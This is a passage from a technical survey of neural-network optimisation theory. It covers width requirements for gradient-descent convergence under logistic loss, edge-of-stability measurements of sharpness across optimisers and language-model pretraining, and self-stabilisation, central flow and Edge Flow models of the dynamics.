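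Their margin assumption is about an infinitely wide network at initialisation, and it also limits how much each neuron can contribute to u. By Hoeffding's inequality, a width of (16K₁²/γ²) log(2n/δ) preserves half of the margin in the finite network. If the weights stay within γ√m/(4K₂) of their initial values, their movement removes at most another quarter of the original margin. At least a quarter then remains, so ‖∇L‖ is at least γ/4 times the average of |ℓ′|.

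Nitanda and colleagues use the descent lemma again to bound the movement without a geometric series. The guaranteed decreases add up to at most log 2, which limits the sum of the squared gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T steps then move the weights by at most √(2ηT log 2). This bound grows with T, so the width must grow in proportion to ηT/γ².

A misclassified example has |ℓ′| of at least ½, so the error rate is at most twice the average of |ℓ′|. Reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε²) steps and therefore requires a width of order 1/(γ⁴ε²). Without the output factor of 1/√m, the required width is of order 1/(γ²ε). Apart from the logarithm in the Hoeffding step, neither width depends on n unless ε does. Classifying all n examples correctly requires ε below 1/n, which means a width of order n²/γ⁴ with the 1/√m factor. Du and colleagues needed n⁶/λ0⁴ for the squared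 loss, but they used ReLU activations and had the harder goal of fitting arbitrary targets exactly.

### Measuring progress against reference weights

A better estimate of the distance reduces the dependence on the number of steps to a power of log T. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, compare the weights with a fixed reference point w* that has a low loss. For any w*,

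‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η∇L · (w(t) − w*) + η²‖∇L‖².

If the loss were convex, the inner product would be at least L(w(t)) − L(w*). The descent lemma bounds the last term by 2η times the decrease in loss over the step. Summing over T steps would then bound the average loss by L(w*) + ‖w* − w(0)‖²/(2ηT).

The network's loss is not convex, but self-bounding limits the damage. The first part of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and the second has norm at most hL, so no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −hL. The resulting error is a small fraction of the loss if √m is much larger than the squared distance to w*. Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove that, for inputs of length at most 1, a width of 18²K₂²‖w* − w(0)‖⁴ guarantees a final loss of at most

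2L(w*) + 5‖w* − w(0)‖²/(2ηT).

Li, Lei and colleagues (2025) used the margin γ to choose the reference point w* = w(0) + (2 log T/γ)u in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. To first order, every signed output at w* is at least 2 log T. If the expansion error is at most half of that, every signed output is at least log T, and the loss is at most log(1 + 1/T), which is below 1/T. The weights therefore need to move only a distance of order log T/γ to make the loss this small.

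A polylogarithmic width can still be very large. For the two-layer tanh network with γ = 0.1, a step size of 1 and 10 million steps, this reference point is about 322 away. The theorem then guarantees a loss of 0.026 at a width of about 2 × 10¹². That width is the same for a hundred examples or a million, as long as the margin stays at 0.1.

### Deep networks and ReLU patterns

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) extends the argument to deep networks with smooth activations. If R is the distance to the reference point, the final loss is at most 4R²/(ηT), provided the step size satisfies the descent lemma and the width m is at least a constant times R⁶ᴰ⁻². This exponent is consistent with Liu and colleagues' bound on the second derivatives, which grows like R³⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾/√m. The second-order error is that bound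 times R², which stays small only if m exceeds R⁶ᴰ⁻².

For deep ReLU networks, Li and colleagues instead bound how many units can switch on or off near the reference weights. A rough estimate for one layer starts with weights that move by R. The squared changes in the units' inputs then sum to about R², so at most about R²/τ² units can change by more than τ. About mτ more units start within τ of the kink, where smaller changes can switch them. The two counts are equal when τ = (R²/m)^(1/3), so a fraction of about (R/√m)^(2/3) of the units can switch. Their combined effect on the output is of order R^(4/3)/m^(1/6). For a whole network, Li and colleagues prove a bound of this form with an extra factor of D^(8/3), up to logarithms.

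The rest of their proof does not need a smooth loss. Because |ℓ′| is at most 1 and at most ℓ, the squared gradient is at most a multiple of the loss, and a small enough step size makes the term η²‖∇L‖² a fraction of ηL. They obtain

‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − w*‖² − ηL(w(t)) + 3ηL(w*).

This inequality bounds the average loss over training, but it does not show that every step lowers the loss.

In *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks that learn a one-variable function on each connection. Gradient descent trains both layers, so the curvature bound grows as the weights move. They use induction to bound the summed loss and the weights' distance from their starting point together, and show that this distance stays within three times the distance from the starting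 point to the reference point.

In all four proofs, the width must be large enough to keep one error term small at distance R, which is of order log T/γ. The table omits constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the required width when all we know about the data is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ0. In that case, the smallest weight change that moves every output by one unit towards its label has length at most √(n/λ0), so γ is at least √(λ0/n).

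| Result | Network | Term to keep small | Width | Width at γ = √(λ0/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | smooth, two layers, fixed output weights | R²/√m | 1/γ⁴ | n²/λ0² |
| Wang and colleagues | Kolmogorov–Arnold, two layers | R³/√m | 1/γ⁶ | n³/λ0³ |
| Taheri and colleagues | smooth, deep | R³ᴰ⁻¹/√m | 1/γ⁶ᴰ⁻² | (n/λ0)³ᴰ⁻¹ |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, deep | D^(8/3)R^(4/3)/m^(1/6) | D¹⁶/γ⁸ | D¹⁶n⁴/λ0⁴ |

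For two-layer networks, the last column is no better than the squared-loss results. In the worst case, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition also gives n²/λ0² for smooth activations, and Song and Yang's general bound for ReLU networks is n⁴/λ0⁴. The logistic loss reduces the required width only when the labels fit the network's initial gradients much better than arbitrary labels would.

Li and colleagues tested a case where this happens. Each input has d coordinates, and the label is the exclusive-or of two of them. The margin γ is of order 1/d and does not depend on the number of examples n. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 128 neurons for 500 steps and found a test error of about 0.15d²/n. The factor 1/γ⁸ in the theorem's width requirement is already about 1.7 million at d = 6, so the networks learned at widths far below those the theorem requires.

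The d²/n scaling comes from the optimisation argument. For smooth networks, Taheri and colleagues bound the gap between test and training loss by a constant times ηG₀²/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps, where G₀, taken to be at least 1, bounds the output gradient at initialisation. The training losses appear in this bound because the loss is self-bounding: an example with a small loss has a small gradient, so replacing it barely changes the final weights. The convergence proof limits the summed loss to order R²/η, so the gap is of order G₀²R²/n. But G₀ can grow exponentially with depth. For deep ReLU networks, Li and colleagues obtain a test loss of order D⁶/(γ²n). Regression has no margin to exploit, and the squared-loss guarantees of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, still require a width polynomial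 in n.

### When all layers train

The 70-fold increase in step size requires the output gradients to stay bounded. If every layer trains, weight changes that raise the outputs also raise their gradients. For example, in the two-weight network with output uv and label +1, the squared length of the output gradient is u² + v² and h is 1. At u = v = 0 the loss is 0.69, so the curvature bound (B² + h)L is also 0.69. By the time the loss reaches 0.01 along u = v, the squared gradient length is 9.2 and the bound is 0.10, only about seven times smaller than at the start.

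Chatterji and colleagues handle this growth in deep networks with smoothed ReLU activations. They extend the two-layer result in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2020). Their curvature bound is proportional to ‖w‖³ᴰ⁺²L(w). They show that ‖w‖ᴰ⁻¹ grows no faster than log(1/L), so the decrease in L eventually outweighs the growth in ‖w‖, and a fixed step size remains safe. Their lower bound on the gradient doesn't rely on a kernel either. Scaling up all the weights of a nearly ReLU network raises every correct output, so the negative gradient points partly along the weights. The loss then falls to zero at a rate of 1/t at any fixed width.

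However, the initial loss must be below 1/n²⁴ᴰ⁻²³, which is 10⁻⁷⁵ for one hidden layer and 1,000 examples. Under a margin assumption, Chatterji and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this level from random weights, but for one hidden layer their bound on the number of steps is of order n²⁶/γ², up to logarithms. Mu and Klabjan prove a weaker result, that the gradient becomes small, but it also covers binary cross-entropy and requires neither a small initial loss nor the margin assumption.

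## Measured curvature from 2021 on: training at the edge of stability

The proofs for smooth networks use a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout training. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. At every step size that trained standard networks in a reasonable time, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, and the loss no longer fell on every step.

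### The sharpness climbs to 2/η

In their main example, Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used the squared loss, averaged over the images, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They stopped training at 99% training accuracy.

With η = 2/600, the threshold 2/η is 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but never reached 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

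With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. The loss fell at every step until the sharpness reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the Hessian's top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature, and each swing was larger than the last. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

On a quadratic, the loss would then have grown without limit. Here, because large oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, the loss came back down and kept falling over long stretches, though not at every step. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this phase the edge of stability.

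They also tested how well a quadratic describes training in each phase. At six points during training, they replaced the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around the current weights and continued gradient descent on the expansion. Before the edge of stability, the loss on the quadratic closely followed the real loss. At the edge, the loss on the quadratic soon diverged while the real loss continued to fall.

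Another experiment shows that the step size limits the sharpness. After 6,000 steps at η = 2/200, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge of stability, 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven small fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy, and in three standard architectures trained on all of CIFAR-10. The sharpness settled somewhat further above 2/η with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

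Some ReLU networks became unstable slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η, perhaps because the Hessian does not capture the kinks in the ReLU function. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals using statistics of the current batch, the sharpness at the iterates sometimes levelled off below 2/η when the step size was very small. When Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness at eight points between consecutive iterates, the maximum reached 2/η.

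### The cost of staying below the threshold

For many networks, gradient descent with different step sizes η follows nearly the same path, the gradient flow, until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Until then, the step size only determines how fast the weights move along this path. The largest fixed step size that stays stable throughout training is therefore 2 divided by the peak sharpness on the path.

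Cohen and colleagues calculated this for a VGG convolutional network with batch normalisation. Along the gradient flow, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2227.6. To stay stable throughout, the step size must therefore be below 2/2227.6, or about 0.000897. The flow took 14.91 units of time to reach 99% accuracy, where a step of size η counts as η units, so gradient descent with a stable step size would need at least 14.91/0.000897, or about 16,622 steps. Gradient descent with η = 0.16 took 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

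The step size of 0.16 is about 178 times the stable limit, and its threshold is 12.5. The number of steps falls by less than a factor of 178 because training at the edge makes less progress per unit of time. The 329 steps cover 52.6 units of time, about 3.5 times what gradient flow needs.

This comparison uses a fixed step size, but a variable one could take longer steps early in training, while the sharpness is still low. A popular rule does this by setting each step size to 1/sharpness. On the tanh network, Cohen and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed step size of 1/(initial sharpness). The rule lowered the loss at every step, but its steps shrank as the sharpness rose, and the fixed step size trained faster even though it often raised the loss. The result was the same with 1.9 in place of 1 in both formulas, which allows nearly the longest stable steps. They made these comparisons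 on only one network, but the results show that requiring the loss to fall at every step can slow training.

### When the sharpness rises less

Progressive sharpening is weaker in the wide networks that the convergence theorems describe. Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient flow for tanh networks with two hidden layers and widths from 32 to 1,024, using five random initialisations at each width. On average, the ratio of peak to initial sharpness fell as width grew. This agrees with the theory, in which the ratio is 1 in the infinite-width limit when each layer divides by √m.

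For the squared loss, most of the sharpness usually comes from the Gauss–Newton term, and so from the tangent kernel. A large rise in sharpness is therefore evidence that the kernel has changed and that training is not lazy.

The sharpness also rises more in deeper networks, on larger datasets and on harder tasks. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units to fit 20 points on a Chebyshev polynomial, a curve that oscillates more as its degree increases. The sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. So on easy tasks, step sizes that satisfy the descent lemma can be practical.

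With cross-entropy, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues studied this drop in a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. The Gauss–Newton term weights each example's output gradients by ℓ″. Without these weights, its largest eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training. The sharpness fell because ℓ″ shrank as the network became more confident, which outweighed the growth in the gradients.

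### What the measurements refute

The measurements refute two common assumptions about full-batch training at ordinary step sizes: that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the path, and that the loss falls at every step. The descent lemma uses the first to derive the second. Choosing a better region cannot make the first assumption hold, because the sharpness exceeds 2/η at the iterates themselves.

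The descent lemma and the convergence theorems still hold, though the theorems assume smaller steps and much wider networks. A short enough step against the gradient still lowers the loss, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues' plots illustrated for VGG-19.

The loss can still fall when the sharpness is above 2/η, and the Taylor identity behind the lemma gives the exact condition. Let g be the gradient and let k be the average curvature along the step,

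k = 2∫₀¹ (1 − t) gᵀ∇²L(w − tηg)g dt / ‖g‖².

Then

L(w − ηg) − L(w) = −η‖g‖²(1 − ηk/2).

The loss rises exactly when the average k is above 2/η. This average cannot exceed the largest sharpness on the segment, and it can be far smaller if the gradient points mostly along flatter directions.

### Curvature along the actual step

Cohen and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes per unit of distance along each step. In two convolutional networks, this quantity was close to zero early in training and jumped to 2/η at the edge of stability. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in the curvature along the gradient for fully connected networks. At the edge, this curvature oscillated closely around 2/η, while the sharpness tended to stay above that value.

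Measured sharpness can be far from the predicted threshold. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimisers, each at five learning rates. For plain gradient descent, the median sharpness at the edge ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times 2/η, increasing with the step size. Across all the optimisers, the ratio of measured to predicted values ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. The highest ratio was for AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients.

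Lee and Lee propose replacing the sharpness with the curvature along the update. For gradient descent, their measure is ηk/2, where η is the step size and k is this curvature. It equals 1 when a step leaves the loss unchanged. Its median stayed at or below about 1 for every optimiser they tested.

This agreement follows partly from arithmetic. When we sum the loss identity over many steps, the left-hand sides add up to the total change in the loss. Suppose the first-order estimates η‖g‖² add up to 100 times the actual decrease, because most of each step goes into oscillation. The average of k, weighted by ‖g‖², must then be within 1% of 2/η. The identity therefore explains why the curvature along the steps is close to 2/η, but not why the sharpness rises.

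*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that in a small model with attention layers, the curvature along each step, averaged from one iterate to the next, equalled 2/η to within 0.2% in every run. The sharpness at the iterates was higher. The top eigenvectors at consecutive iterates were 74 to 88 degrees apart, and the absolute cosine between the step and the top eigenvector was only 0.08 to 0.42. The oscillation in this model therefore involves many directions of similar curvature, rather than the single steep direction of the simplest account.

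### Thresholds for momentum and minibatches

Momentum adds a fraction b of the previous step to the current one. On a quadratic with curvature a and its minimum at zero, the standard version, due to Polyak, gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + b − ηa)xₜ − bxₜ₋₁.

At the stability threshold, x changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Substituting xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ and xₜ₋₁ = −xₜ gives ηa = 2 + 2b, so the threshold is 2(1 + b)/η. Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient at a point further along the direction of the previous step, which lowers the threshold to 2(1 + b)/((1 + 2b)η). Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network with both kinds of momentum, and each time the sharpness rose to the method's threshold and levelled off there.

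Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random minibatch. The estimate equals the full gradient g on average, with some covariance matrix C. To second order, the expected change in the full training loss is

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + tr(HC)),

where H is the Hessian at the current weights. The term tr(HC) is the average extra curvature cost of the noise. If it is as large as gᵀHg, the largest step size that lowers the expected loss is halved. Since C shrinks roughly in proportion to the batch size, smaller batches call for smaller steps or a flatter region.

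Cohen and colleagues estimated this expected change while training the tanh network with η = 0.01 and batches of 32. After the first part of training, a step sometimes raised the expected loss and sometimes lowered it. At the same weights, a step with η = 0.005 or a batch size of 64 would consistently have lowered it, and a step with η = 0.02 or a batch size of 16 would consistently have raised it. When they trained with any one of these four settings instead, its steps again sometimes raised the expected loss and sometimes lowered it. Training therefore seems to settle where its own step size and batch size are on the border between lowering the expected loss and raising it.

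The full-batch sharpness does not reveal this balance. With large batches it still rises to about 2/η, but with smaller batches it stays lower and may not settle at any fixed value. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore defined an "edge of stochastic stability" in terms of batch sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the formula as the average over minibatches of

g_BᵀH_Bg_B / ‖g_B‖²,

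where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the minibatch's own loss. Batch sharpness hovers around 2/η, according to Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At that value, a typical step leaves the loss on its own minibatch about unchanged, to second order.

Cai and colleagues object that when the batch is the whole dataset, batch sharpness becomes the curvature along the gradient rather than the largest eigenvalue used in the original definition. Instead, they ask whether the average squared distance from the minimum would stay bounded if training continued on a random quadratic.

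Variation in curvature between minibatches lowers the stability threshold even if the average curvature stays the same. In one dimension, suppose the curvature has mean a and standard deviation s across minibatches. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by (1 − ηa)² + η²s² and adds a contribution from gradient noise. The average squared distance stays bounded if η is below 2a/(a² + s²). With a = 200, this limit is 0.01 for s = 0, the full-batch value, and 0.005 for s = 200.

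### Adam and other ways of measuring distance

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, uses momentum and divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. If D is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2), called the preconditioned sharpness. Its threshold is 2(1 + b)/((1 − b)η). The extra factor of 1 − b appears because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − b before adding it to the momentum. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) credits Cohen and others (2022) with showing that the preconditioned sharpness rises to this threshold in full-batch training and stays near it.

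Fong and Yang find that the preconditioned curvature can also stay well above the threshold. For example, if a weight has no gradient, its running estimate decays towards zero, so its preconditioned curvature can become very large. Adam never moves that weight, so the curvature has no effect on training.

They therefore measured the preconditioned curvature along the gradient, which they call the active curvature. In a residual network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the active curvature stayed near the threshold for most of training. This held even without momentum, where the preconditioned sharpness was well above the threshold. They found the same in other architectures, including the language model GPT-2 medium. Near the threshold, consecutive gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions.

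Unlike gradient descent, Adam can stay near its threshold even on a quadratic with fixed curvature. Larger oscillations increase the gradients and therefore the estimates in D, which shortens the steps. The steps lengthen again as the oscillations shrink.

Other methods measure step length with a different norm and take the step that lowers the linear estimate of the loss most for its length. For these methods, Islamov and colleagues defined the generalised sharpness as the largest value of dᵀHd over all d of length 1 in that norm. For a convex quadratic, gradient descent in this norm converges from every starting point if the generalised sharpness is below 2/η.

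When the generalised sharpness exceeds 2/η, whether gradient descent diverges depends on the norm. On a convex quadratic, ordinary gradient descent then diverges from almost every starting point. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that this holds for all convex quadratics only if the norm comes from an inner product. In one of their two-dimensional examples, with step sizes between 4/3 and 2, descent converges from some ranges of starting directions and diverges from others. The generalised sharpness gives only the first threshold, 4/3.

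The table lists the thresholds, with values for η = 0.01 and b = 0.9.

| Method | Curvature | Threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | sharpness | 2(1 + b)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | sharpness | 2(1 + b)/((1 + 2b)η) | about 136 |
| Minibatches, no momentum | batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Adam, full batch | preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + b)/((1 − b)η) | 3,800 |
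| Gradient descent in another norm | generalised sharpness | 2/η (first threshold) | 200 |

Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to approximately 1. Its steps therefore do not shrink with the gradient, so we have to divide the generalised sharpness by the size of the gradient before comparing it with 2/η.

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon without momentum in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, when the sharpness equals 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. With Muon, these three conditions do not coincide. In the 130-million-parameter runs, the generalised sharpness was still below 2/η when the curvature along the update reached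 the level at which the expected loss stops falling. Consecutive updates were far from exact reversals, though larger batches brought them closer.

### Measurements on language models

Cohen and colleagues had already trained a small Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the WikiText-2 dataset with full-batch gradient descent for 15,000 steps. The sharpness rose to 2/η at every step size they tried. Sharpness is harder to measure in larger models because computing it requires many Hessian-vector products, and fast implementations of attention often do not support second derivatives.

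Kalra and colleagues avoid computing second derivatives by testing how far the weights can move along the current update before the loss exceeds its starting value. If this happens at step size η_c, they define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. For gradient descent, the loss identity shows that the critical sharpness equals the average curvature k along a step of size η_c. Finding η_c usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

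They trained GPT-style models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This shrinkage, called weight decay, lowers the threshold only from 2/η = 2,000 to 1,999.9 at a typical strength of 0.1 and η = 0.001. The preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the learning rate decayed. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern but oscillated below the threshold during the constant phase.

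Kalra and colleagues then measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The critical sharpness fell rapidly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also finds that language models move from sharp regions to flatter ones early in training. The later rise in OLMo-2 shows that progressive sharpening occurs at this scale, but not that the model trained at the edge of stability, because the threshold was also rising as the learning rate fell.

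Cai and colleagues tested directly for the edge of stability at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 AdamW runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They first had to deal with negative curvature, which makes gradient descent on a quadratic diverge at every positive step size. Along a direction with curvature −a, each step multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 + ηa. They found negative curvature throughout pre-training. After warm-up, its magnitude was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature, but that was enough to make the quadratic approximation diverge while real training stayed stable.

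To isolate the effect of the step size, they added a quadratic penalty that cancels the estimated negative curvature. They then simulated the optimiser on the resulting quadratic at several learning rates, using the same sequence of minibatches each time. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulated weights begin to diverge at a learning rate close to the one used in training. In one example, the weights stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

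Most, but not all, checkpoints were at the edge. Training left the edge after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and in some runs it did not return. With small batches, training was mostly not at the edge. For the smallest model on one dataset, Cai and colleagues found that training was at the edge for much more of the run with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than with 256. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared tended to be larger for datasets that allowed larger batches without a noticeably worse final loss.

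Language models can also benefit from steps that temporarily raise the loss. Chen and colleagues increased Muon's learning rate at intermediate checkpoints of their 22-million and 130-million-parameter models. In some cases the loss rose at first but the validation loss was lower by the end of training. But when Cai and colleagues set the peak learning rate to 0.04, about ten times the estimated stability threshold on average, the final loss was worse than at lower rates.

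## Why the loss still falls when the descent lemma does not apply

At the edge of stability, swings along the direction of greatest curvature would grow without limit if the loss were quadratic. Damian and colleagues use the cubic term of the Taylor expansion to explain why the swings stop growing. Large swings push the weights towards regions where this curvature, called the sharpness, is lower, which brings it back below 2/η. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilisation.

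### The third-order term

Let S(w) be the sharpness at w, let w* be a point where it equals 2/η, and let u be the unit eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue there. For a small displacement d = w − w*, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) ≈ ∇L + ∇²L d + ½∇³L(d, d),

where the derivatives on the right are those at w*. The last term contains the gradient of dᵀ∇²L(w)d when we hold d fixed. If the displacement is mostly along u, so that d ≈ xu, this is x² times the gradient of the curvature along u. That gradient equals ∇S when the largest eigenvalue is unique, because a small rotation of the eigenvector does not change the eigenvalue to first order.

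The oscillation therefore adds ½x²∇S to the gradient. Gradient descent moves in the direction opposite to this term, which lowers the sharpness. Because x is squared, swings to either side lower the sharpness, so the reduction builds up even though the swings cancel.

Two quantities describe the process: the displacement x along u, and y = ∇S·d, which is approximately S(w) − 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S and ρ = ‖∇S‖². A positive α means that following the gradient raises the sharpness, which is progressive sharpening. In the simplest case, where ∇S is perpendicular to u and the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S, one step gives

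xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ρxₜ²/2).

The first equation is gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature 2/η + y. In the second, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness by ηα per step and the oscillation lowers it by ηρx²/2. The two effects balance when |x| = √(2α/ρ).

### One cycle in numbers

Damian and colleagues give a toy loss with three weights that follows these equations exactly. The loss has a constant slope of 1 in the third weight, so it can keep falling in that direction. With η = 0.01, α = 100 and ρ = 20,000, the threshold is 200 and the balance point is |x| = 0.1. The table shows gradient descent starting from x = 0.01, with the curvature along the steep direction initially at exactly 200.

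| Step | Curvature | Size of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 209.9 | 0.015 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 219.0 | 0.058 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 220.5 | 0.119 | 1.22 |
| 31 | 194.8 | 0.306 | 8.85 |
| 37 | 169.6 | 0.072 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 181.5 | 0.0016 | −0.41 |
| 69 | 200.5 | 0.0002 | −0.69 |

At first the curvature rises by about 1 per step and the oscillation is too small to matter. Once |x| passes 0.1, the curvature starts to fall. It drops below 200 at step 31, when the oscillation is at its largest and the loss peaks. The oscillation then shrinks quickly, and progressive sharpening raises the curvature back to 200. The loss ends 0.70 lower than it started.

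The next cycle starts from a much smaller oscillation, so the curvature overshoots further before |x| grows large enough to stop its rise. In the limit of small steps, the cycles repeat exactly. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles died down after a few repetitions, and |x| settled near its balance point.

### The path underneath the oscillation

Damian and colleagues explain the long-run fall in the loss by comparing gradient descent with a path constrained to the set of weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. Each step of this path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point in the set. By a version of the descent lemma, the loss falls at every step of the constrained path. The loss of gradient descent is higher by about x²/η, which is 1 at the balance point of the example. Since x stays bounded, the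 decrease along the constrained path eventually outweighs the fluctuations in this extra loss.

Their theorem makes this precise when ε = η√α is small. It assumes that, along the constrained path,

- the negative gradient keeps a substantial component in the direction that raises the sharpness;
- only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and the second stays below c/η for some c < 2;
- the fourth derivatives of the loss are at most a constant multiple of η times the square of the third derivatives;
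- negative curvature is small, and the second and third derivatives are well below their worst case in directions other than u.

The equations then predict the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, with errors that are small relative to the oscillation. The guarantee holds only for a number of steps of order 1/ε, and only if the oscillation never becomes much smaller than its size at the balance point. The cycle in the table may not meet this second condition, because x falls to about 0.2% of that size.

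Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer. They trained the first two on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the Transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences. With the squared loss, the predictions closely followed all three quantities. Gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away from both. They stopped each run when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, so these tests do not cover several unstable directions at once. In a separate run with several unstable directions, the dynamics looked much more chaotic.

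The predictions were less reliable for ResNet-18 and for the logistic loss, where the fourth derivatives are often too large. Damian and colleagues therefore replaced the quadratic along u with the actual loss, and the revised predictions worked in every setting they tried. They also explain why the sharpness can settle slightly above 2/η if the loss along u rises faster than a quadratic, and slightly below it if the loss rises more slowly.

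The constrained path may also have no minimum to reach. For the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)², the flattest minimum has sharpness 2. Chen and Bruna (2023) point out in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* that no minimum satisfies the constraint when η is above 1.

### Central flow and Edge Flow

If the oscillation averages out, a differential equation might describe the remaining path. Cohen, Damian and colleagues proposed such an equation, the central flow, in 2025. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, describes it as gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

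With one unstable direction, we can derive the central flow from the third-order term. The gradient averaged over the oscillation is ∇L + ½v∇S, where v is the average of x². Moving against this averaged gradient changes the sharpness at the rate α − ½vρ, so the sharpness stays at 2/η only if v = 2α/ρ. The central flow uses this value of v at every moment. With several unstable directions, v becomes a covariance matrix. To find it, we need to compute the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and solve a small constrained matrix problem at each step.

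Edge Flow instead gives the oscillation its own equation. It follows a centre c, a unit direction u and a size x, and treats gradient descent as jumping between c + xu and c − xu:

dc/dt = −½[∇L(c + xu) + ∇L(c − xu)],

du/dt = 2[∇²L(c)u − (uᵀ∇²L(c)u)u],

dx/dt = (S(c) − 2/η)x.

The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, which contains the same ½x²∇S term. The second equation turns u towards the top eigenvector, and the third makes the oscillation grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. No equation directly holds the sharpness at 2/η. If x starts at zero, it stays at zero, and Edge Flow reduces to gradient flow.

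To simulate Edge Flow, Marion divides the time covered by one gradient descent step, η, into K smaller steps. Each smaller step requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, so even K = 1 takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent.

Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each with the squared loss and with cross-entropy. The networks had between 293,000 and 661,000 weights and trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, for 2,000 to 4,500 steps. In all six cases, the plotted loss and sharpness of Edge Flow stayed close to those of gradient descent. With cross-entropy, Edge Flow also matched the point at which training left the edge of stability.

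Marion ran the central flow only on the convolutional network with the squared loss. Both the central flow and Edge Flow predicted the training loss well there, and their weights stayed closer to each other than to those of gradient descent. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, gradient descent overshot this threshold and then oscillated around it with shrinking swings. Edge Flow reproduced this pattern because its oscillation takes time to grow, while the central flow held the sharpness at the threshold. A third model, Rod Flow, did not stabilise the sharpness in Marion's comparison on a small fully connected network.

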